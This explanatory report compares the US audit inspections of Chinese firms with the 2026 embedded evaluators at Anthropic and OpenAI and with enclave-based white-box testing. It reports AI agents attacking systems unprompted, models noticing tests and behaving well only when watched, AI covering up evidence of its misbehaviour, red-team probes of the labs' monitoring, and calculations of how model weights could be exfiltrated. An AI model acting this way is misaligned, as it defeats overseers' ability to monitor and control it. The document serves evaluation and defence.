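In December 2020 an American law, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, set a penalty for the refusal. If a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from inspecting auditors "completely" for three years in a row, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those auditors. Congress cut the three years to two in December 2022.

The PCAOB made its first finding against China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It named 35 firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC went on to identify more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. The companies would suffer for their government's decision. The finding covered the whole of each jurisdiction, so China couldn't avoid the ban by opening only the harmless files. Fischer suggested that China could instead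 delist the companies it considered "too sensitive to comply" from American exchanges and open the files of all the rest.

On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's August *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists the main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its staff would see complete working papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview or take testimony from anyone involved in the audits. In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*, Gensler (2022), who chaired the SEC, adds that the PCAOB could pass what it learned to his agency.

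China got one concession on confidentiality. Inspectors would be allowed to read certain items, such as information that identifies individuals, but not take copies away. Gensler said the PCAOB had accepted such view-only procedures in some other countries.

The two governments described the deal differently. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) pointed out that the Chinese statement said the sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance" to plan inspections, which sounds like more Chinese influence than the American version allowed. The PCAOB sensibly tested whether China would keep to the agreement instead of relying on its signature. An AI company and its auditor could also sign the same contract and expect different things from it.

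Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said the access was possible only because of the new law (PCAOB, 2022). The timing supports her, though she had a reason to flatter Congress. Thirteen years of talks before the law had produced one unfinished inspection and a memorandum that barely worked. The CSRC began helping with the PCAOB's document requests in three investigations in April 2022, four months after the finding against it and before there was any agreement. The view-only procedure probably made the deal easier for China to accept, but it is unlikely to explain the change, because the PCAOB had long been willing to accommodate other countries' laws in similar ways.

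China said for years that the files were too secret to show, but it showed them once about 200 companies risked losing their place on the American market if it refused. Whether an AI company claims that an audit is too dangerous may likewise depend partly on what it would lose by refusing, and a law on AI audits could change that. A company that dropped the claim might still have been sincere, because it could have accepted a real risk to avoid a bigger loss.

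### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The first inspections under the agreement ran from September to November 2022. The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to carry out inspections and investigations, according to its December *FACT SHEET* (2022). The inspection team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual.

The PCAOB picked two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. To test the agreement, it chose audits of the kinds China had kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It began with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. After the firms gave more detail about their work supporting other lead auditors, it added one such job at each. It added an eighth audit because of something one firm disclosed on the first day.

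The last three choices are useful to copy. An auditor limited to a fixed list of an AI company's systems can't do much if an engineer mentions a backup server that isn't on it. The right to add to the list during the visit lets the auditor follow up on what people say, and makes it riskier for the company to leave something off.

However, the PCAOB gave the firms and the Chinese authorities a few weeks' notice of which audits it would inspect, telling them once the agreement had been signed. That much notice is tolerable for audits that are already finished, although someone could still tamper with a file. It would be far too much for an audit of live permissions.

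The inspectors read thousands of pages on site. According to the PCAOB, the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing and arranged every interview it asked for. They also handed over copies of the documents it wanted to keep, one batch halfway through the visit and another at the end. Asking for the first batch early was a good precaution, because the inspectors would still have had time to object if China had refused. The witnesses for the investigations appeared on schedule, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on November 11.

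Chinese officials were therefore involved throughout, transferring the papers and arranging for the witnesses to appear. But they could no longer decide which files, or which lines in them, the Americans could read. Without that change, the room in Hong Kong would have been of little use, because the trial inspection had failed over gaps in the papers.

The right to keep copies lets a supervisor check an inspector's conclusion and gives the inspector evidence if the firm later disputes a document's contents. With a view-only item, the inspector keeps only notes. View-only access therefore suits details that don't affect the conclusion, such as a customer's name. In an audit of an AI company's access controls, the text of prompts in a log could be view-only without much loss. But if the permission list were also view-only and the auditor reported that three people could copy the weights, the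 company could claim that the auditor had misread the list. The two sides might solve this by leaving a sealed copy of the list with a third party.

In its accounts, the PCAOB mentions no leak of Chinese secrets through the inspectors. But those accounts are about whether China gave access, and they contain little about how the staff protected what they took home.

### What the inspectors found and published

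On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB's board voted to withdraw its findings against China and Hong Kong, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. The vote concerned only inspectors' access, and Williams warned that it was not "a clean bill of health" for the accounting firms.

In May 2023 the PCAOB (2023) released its reports on the two firms. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they read at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*. A deficiency was serious if the inspectors believed the firm hadn't obtained enough evidence to support its opinion on a company's accounts or financial controls. Williams called the rates unacceptable.

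Seven failures out of eight is a bad result, but it isn't a measure of the two firms' overall work. KPMG Huazhen was the main auditor of 30 companies under the PCAOB's rules and had a smaller part in the audits of 77 more. The inspectors read four of its files, which they had picked partly for risk. The PCAOB cautions that its results aren't necessarily comparable between firms or over time. Williams had said in December that the early findings resembled those from first inspections in other countries, which would mean the secrecy had been hiding bad work of a fairly ordinary kind.

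Investors could learn from the reports which firm had failed and how often. But when inspectors find a weakness in a firm's quality control system, the firm has a year to correct it, and the weakness is published only if the firm doesn't do so to the PCAOB's satisfaction. American law also forbids the PCAOB to give details of particular investigations.

The one-year rule would partly address an AI company's fear of a public report like the ones on Huawei, because the company could keep the description of a security weakness unpublished by fixing it within a year. But if the weakness let an executive run a model without leaving a log, a year would be too long to wait, because that executive might be in charge of the repair. The auditor would need to tell the board or a regulator immediately.

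### Shanghai in 2026

The PCAOB must consider at least once a year whether it still has complete access. In December 2025, its page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect against any country. But SEC chair Paul Atkins has said that the PCAOB's new board members will look into suspicions that China is gaming the agreement, according to MLex's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*.

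In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to keep the 2022 agreement going while Washington examines it more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side repeated that it wasn't lowering its standards in China, and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation.

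One way to game an agreement like this would be to keep awkward papers out of a file before the inspectors ask for it. Inspectors might never notice that a page was missing, though they would notice if it was blacked out. The threat of a trading ban was enough to open the files in 2022, but a ban would also hurt the American investors the PCAOB is supposed to protect. Even if inspectors noticed a missing paper, the PCAOB would have to decide whether it justified starting the process towards a ban. China may therefore be able to get away with small obstructions.

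## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

China opened its audit files under the threat of a trading ban. Anthropic and OpenAI faced no such threat when they agreed to admit outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, so they could negotiate over what the evaluators would see and could publish.

### The promises of September 2026

That summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In one case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this attack as one reason to slow AI development. He proposed that outsiders confirm that companies were taking enough time to make their models safe.

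Under the proposal, each leading company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, and would report incidents. They would also help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies.

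According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI also promised them "editorial independence". Neither phrase rules out redactions, so a company could still remove the facts behind an evaluator's conclusion without changing the conclusion itself.

Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have a legal right to be there, so a bank can't remove them for asking unwelcome questions, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation.

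Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on September 18. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which included attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their makers intended) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). None of the listed tasks concerns which Anthropic staff can access the model weights. But the announcement described a broader role for embedded evaluators in general, who could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They could then judge how the company operates and whether it keeps its safety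 commitments.

Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### What METR may see and publish

METR, the nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, received the most detailed terms. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's employee-like access had begun. The update also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator alongside Accenture, and said that Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

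Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

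Suppose METR wants to know whether a new Anthropic model cheated on one of its tests. An evaluator outside the company would send Anthropic a question and wait for an answer that several people might have checked first. If someone had run the test twice, the evaluator would be unlikely to find out, because they wouldn't know to ask. An evaluator with a company laptop should be able to find the results, notice the second run, and ask the engineer why it was done.

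The laptops also protect Anthropic. If the evaluators work only on them, the files stay on a network that Anthropic controls, and METR's office doesn't become a second store of secrets like the Field Detachment's offices.

Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and information about model design. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

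This last right discourages Anthropic from blacking out facts just because they are embarrassing, since METR could say so publicly. But METR can only complain, because it has no judge to appeal to.

Access is also of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

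### The dispute over publication

Two days before Anthropic announced METR's terms, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to rivals.

Under one proposal, the companies' employees would observe the evaluators as they worked. Courts allow something similar when an expert reads a rival's source code, but an observer would do more harm in an AI company. An engineer who knows that two administrators share a password is less likely to mention it with a colleague from the security department in the room. The company could reasonably monitor the evaluators' computers for large downloads but leave their interviews private.

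Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a milder version of the court rule that keeps a company's competitors from serving as experts. It wouldn't stop an evaluator from moving to a rival the following month, and its effect depends heavily on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. METR published a test of OpenAI's systems on October 22, a week before its assessment at Anthropic finished. If the ban covered only individuals, METR could still send different people to each company. Extending it to organisations could leave the companies competing for a few qualified evaluators, and would prevent anyone from comparing one company's controls with another's.

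The companies' position seems to have softened during the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that until at least October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. Accenture only started in September, so this rule probably applies to it, and its first reports may need Anthropic's approval. That seems to conflict with publishing findings "without editorial control". A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar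 system, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without having the power to block it.

OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Stan adds that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters and already in use at some AI companies, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If the contract goes that far, it gives evaluators more freedom to publish than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has described. That freedom may apply only in certain circumstances, such as an emergency.

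Reuters' sources may have had an interest in the outcome, since evaluators gain from public pressure on the companies. But in the replies Stan reports, neither company denied wanting some control over publication.

### Why evidence about risk can be a trade secret

Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what a company considers crucial intellectual property. The speed of AI research is a good example.

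Safety researchers worry that AI systems will take over more of the work of building their successors, so that each generation arrives faster and people have less time to find its flaws. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year. If the company also trained them with far more computing power than usual, that may explain the change. If its computing power grew at the normal rate, AI may be doing much of the research, and each improvement could speed up the next.

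An evaluator can't tell these explanations apart without knowing how much computing power the company used. A rival would want the same figure because it shows how much the rival must spend to keep up, or whether a cheaper method exists. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't publish. Both companies may also soon go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gives them another reason to guard anything a competitor could use.

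A report on internal access controls would create less of this conflict. Knowing how many people can copy the weights on their own wouldn't help a rival train a better model. It might help a thief, but the company can fix the weakness before the report comes out.

### What METR published from the private evidence

METR had been reading Anthropic's unpublished material for about a year before the October announcement. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot version of the company's risk reports, which set out the dangers Anthropic sees in its own models. METR says Anthropic gave it existing internal documents without redactions, answered questions in writing, and let it interview key employees.

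The later reviews differ in how much METR saw and how much Anthropic removed:

| Subject of METR's review | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, in the February 2026 risk report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | No specific passages |
| Misalignment, in the August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report only | Nothing |
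| Automated research, in the August 2026 risk report | The private version, with extensive other unpublished data | METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, October 2026 | Interviews and internal data | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The February details come from METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it asked only for small changes, which didn't alter the conclusions.

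Anthropic removed more from the assessment in which METR had deep access to its data than from the other reviews. This makes sense, because an evaluator who has read only a carefully written report has few secrets to reveal. Better access for the evaluator therefore doesn't necessarily let the public see more evidence. But there are so few reviews that their subjects may explain the difference just as well as the level of access does.

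METR published the October assessment on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

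The estimate rests partly on an index of test scores that Anthropic keeps. METR calculated that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

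Readers who want to narrow that range would need the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

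For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it had announced on October 15 limit redactions to narrow categories. METR began the work two months before that announcement, so it may have done the whole assessment under older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for METR's future work. METR's next high-access report should show whether Anthropic can still remove most of the best evidence under the narrower categories.

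Even so, METR had better access than the American inspectors whose trial inspection in China failed over blacked-out papers. METR read the evidence in full and reached its own conclusion before the redactions were made, so they limited only what everyone else could check.

### A sentence missing from the public report

METR read the private August risk report and disclosed something that Anthropic's public version had left out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the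 company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below two. Leaving out Anthropic's doubts also doesn't seem to have protected any trade secret. A precise estimate might tell a rival a little about Anthropic's progress, but admitting that the figure could be above two reveals much less than the underlying data would.

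METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. An evaluator with access to the private report was therefore able to disagree publicly with the company on an important point, and Anthropic let the disagreement stand.

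In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had warned in September that such verdicts aren't enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' training may simply have taught their models to do well on the available tests, so an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers can't challenge that judgement or use the evidence to develop better standards.

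METR's own report supports the argument, because it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the same data differently.

The argument applies less to access controls, where an auditor can test a fairly exact claim. If one engineer tries to copy a dummy file and succeeds, the result needs little interpretation. The public could put more trust in a short verdict on such a test, provided it knew what the auditor had tried and who had chosen the engineer.

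### How close the evaluators have come to internal access controls

METR's list of publications up to early November 2026 contains no report devoted to who at an AI company can copy the weights or run a model without leaving a log. Its closest work is about the systems that monitor what a company's own AI agents do inside the company and are meant to raise an alarm when one misbehaves.

One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, with Anthropic's agreement, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a report published in March 2026. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities.

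These tests looked for ways a misbehaving AI could escape notice. A dishonest executive is a different adversary, with authority over the people who run the monitoring, but some of the weaknesses may overlap. If an agent can delete the record of what it did, an administrator with the same permissions probably can too. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record AI behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Protecting these tools would also make it harder for people to hide their own misconduct.

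METR's tests of monitoring were also small, taking one or two people three weeks at each company, whereas the Huawei centre had about 40 staff. Testing whether one person can copy a dummy file shouldn't take many more people than METR used.

Embedded evaluators are well placed to run one because they already work in the building, can ask engineers how the emergency accounts work, and can choose on the day which engineer should try to copy the file. But METR has roughly the same tools at Anthropic as the company's own risk teams, which could be a serious limit. An executive who wanted to run a secret model would presumably hide it from the risk teams first, which would also hide it from METR. To look for such a model, the evaluators would need to read things that most employees can't, including permission lists, security logs and records of how much computing each project used.

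### The evaluators' own security and funding

The companies' fear of leaks has some basis in METR's experience. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run publicly available models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its public systems, and one tried but failed to get at internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. After investigating with security consultants, METR (2026) believed that nobody had reached sensitive information in either incident, but it called them near-misses and increased its security spending.

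This is a better record than the Field Detachment's. Neither incident involved an evaluator taking secrets to a rival, which is the danger the companies raised in the talks.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is large enough to survive without the contract, but it has a valuable business relationship to protect when it decides how harsh a report should be.

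### The White House accord

The US government has asked more companies to accept outside auditors, without making it compulsory. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as including a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

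| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

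The commitments are voluntary, and none sets a date by which an auditor must finish or specifies what the auditor may see or publish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and then spend months arguing about access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their evaluators over publication. Anthropic could perhaps meet the deadline by citing Accenture, which it had already hired. The pledge may have more effect on signatories that don't yet have outside evaluators.

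Another problem is that the auditors arrive a month before the companies have to set their minimum standards, so until then they may have little to measure a company against. They could use that month to get the companies to write standards that an outsider can test. For example, a single test could disprove the claim that "no one person can copy the weights", while a standard such as "we restrict access to model weights" is nearly impossible to fail.

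The board committee could be as useful as the auditor. If the auditor finds that the chief executive can switch off the logs, the report should go to people the chief executive doesn't control. But the companies have promised only to aim for a meeting by the end of January, and the committee would learn little about management if it read only management's summary.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty comparable to the trading ban that led to the opening of the Chinese files. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress or other lawmakers go further. The essay suggests five principles for a law on the most advanced AI. One is embedded evaluators, and another is testing and auditing.

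## Locked rooms and sealed hardware for testing AI models

METR's staff at Anthropic could read unpublished documents and question engineers, but some safety tests need access to the inside of the model. Many outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they could also study the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because models can recognise a test, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass a black-box test, but its activations might show that it had noticed.

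The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, doesn't specify what this means in practice. AI companies have a strong reason to interpret the term narrowly. Unlike audits of access controls, white-box tests require access to a model's weights, so companies' fear of theft applies fully to these tests.

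### A guarded room for the auditor

In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them released it. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish warned that AI companies might react to such leaks by limiting auditors to black-box access. That would protect the weights but make it almost impossible to study a model's internal workings.

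One proposal is to use a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of room in which American officials read secret intelligence. The auditor hands over their phone and belongings at the door, then works inside with full access to the model. The walls block sound and radio signals, the guards carry weapons, and staff regularly search the room for devices left behind. The room needs computers powerful enough to run the model, or a connection to outside machines that can.

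Someone has to pay to build and maintain the room, and the auditor has to travel to it. Volkov and colleagues believed that such rooms could easily be worth the money in cities with many AI companies and at universities, some of which might already have one to share. But they left the calculations for later, and didn't know whether working there would make an auditor 20 per cent less productive or ten times slower. If auditors worked ten times slower, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would have taken more than two years.

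A room for auditors would also not have stopped Mistral's partners from leaking its model, since they had it to build products with, as the post acknowledges. A room at a university would need its own copy of the weights or a link to the company's machines, and either would give thieves another target.

The post also proposes a milder measure, a locked-down laptop that connects only to the company's research system. It would have no USB port, printer or external screen, and the company could lock it remotely if the auditor behaved oddly. The auditor could take information out only by reading it off the screen. If the model's weights fill one terabyte (a trillion bytes) and each byte takes two characters to write down, someone copying five characters a second would need more than 12,000 years to copy them all.

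A camera would be much faster. If the screen showed 5,000 bytes at a time and changed 30 times a second, a video could capture the whole model in about 11 weeks. The company could prevent this by ensuring its software never displays the weights. Still, the calculation shows why phones are banned from a SCIF, and why a laptop is less secure at the auditor's home than in a guarded room.

### Sealed hardware in place of a guard

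Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has worked on a different solution since at least 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell examined how outsiders could safely study a model's internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, presents a design with the same aim. It combines a secure enclave with an interface for taking measurements and a controlled channel for releasing the results.

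An enclave protects a model's weights while the model is running, which ordinary encryption can't do. A company can encrypt the weights on a disk or while sending them over a network, but a computer needs full access to them to run the model, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential computing. Whoever administers an ordinary computer can therefore read the weights while the model runs. In an enclave, the chip encrypts its working memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that no software, including the cloud provider's, can read this key, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data.

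The chip can also prove which software it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip unique secret numbers, from which the chip derives a key for signing reports. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a checksum of it, called a hash. The auditor supplies a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the list of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip then sends the signed report to the auditor, who compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends the test questions only if they all match.

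This is the comparison between inspected and running code that the Huawei centre found difficult, and it still depends on builds that come out the same every time. A hash of the weights can similarly show that the enclave loaded a particular model, but the company would have to prove separately that customers or staff use the same one.

The design's second part, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, gives the evaluator measurements without revealing the weights. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises tests could send it 500 ordinary requests and 500 obvious tests, and have a program inside the enclave check whether the activations differ between the two groups. The program might report that it could tell the groups apart 93 per cent of the time.

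Pour Demain's version would also let evaluators alter a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They could find out which of the model's specialised parts handle a question, and measure how strongly each piece of the question affects the answer.

The last part, the exit, checks and limits everything that leaves. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the enclave technology is ready to use, but the interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

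### How a limit on outgoing data protects the weights

Suppose the one-terabyte model sits in an enclave that lets out at most ten megabytes a day, and the evaluation lasts 30 days. At most 300 megabytes, or 0.03 per cent of the model, can leave, even if the evaluator disguises pieces of the weights as test results and every piece passes the checks. Taking the whole model would require 100,000 days, or about 274 years. If the evaluator could compress it to a quarter of its size, taking it would still require about 68 years.

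The company can enforce this limit without understanding the results. It also doesn't have to rely entirely on software, because a network cable can carry only so much data, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Ten megabytes a day is about 930 bits a second, so a line that slow would enforce the limit even if someone broke into the computer that controls the exit.

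The limit also restricts honest evaluators. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), the activations for a single token take up 1.6 megabytes. An evaluator could take home the raw activations for only six tokens a day, so they would have to do nearly all their analysis inside the enclave, with tools they had chosen before seeing the data or tools the company later agreed to approve.

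Such a limit protects trade secrets much less, because they can be very small. A description of an unusual training method might fit on one page. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. So someone, or a program that both sides trust, still has to check the content of what leaves. A company could allow only a fixed table of numbers out, but an evaluator who found something unexpected would then have no way to describe it.

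### Google's double-blind test

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test in which an AI company hid its model's weights from an outside evaluator while the evaluator hid its questions from the company (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluator wanted to protect its questions because a company that sees them may train its next model on them, even by accident, and inflate its score.

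The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, according to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That trial used only public material, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test had just five questions.

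The 2026 test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. AVERI, a nonprofit that develops standards for AI audits, tested it with questions on topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

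Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which one side starts the enclave and can turn it off but has no other special powers. Both sides request the signed list of software and check it. Each then uploads its secrets and code, and the enclave runs the test only after both have approved the code. It sends the results to the recipients both sides have agreed on.

Approving code is awkward when it contains trade secrets. The plan was to let each side black out parts of its program, while the enclave guaranteed that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list. If none of those functions can send data anywhere, the hidden code can't either. But Google's model depended on proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering work. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing it couldn't inspect all the code.

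Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds. Enclaves are supposed to protect users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested, so AVERI had weaker protection from Google than Google had from AVERI.

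The first half of that protection matters most to a company worried about its secrets, and the test is a good sign that it can work. But the evaluators only asked questions and scored the answers. They didn't examine activations, so the test couldn't show whether an interface for white-box measurements would protect the weights equally well. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing speed did.

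### How much the sealing slows a test

Pour Demain has measured how much an enclave slows the inspection of a model's internals. Its technical brief used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 processors, with a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute that copies out activations. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the brief gives the slowdown from the enclave as 33 to 38 per cent. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is tolerable.

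Their breakdown suggests that the top of that range comes from a different model:

| How the model ran | Time unsealed | Time sealed | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without the usual shortcut | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| With the inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Turning off the shortcut in the second row explains most of the slowdown. An ordinary processor sends instructions to the AI processors, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. Software normally uses a shortcut, recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single instruction for each token. The inspection tool turns this off because it has to run its own code at every layer, which a replay would skip. Every instruction then has to cross the link between the processors separately, and in an enclave each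 crossing takes longer because the link is encrypted.

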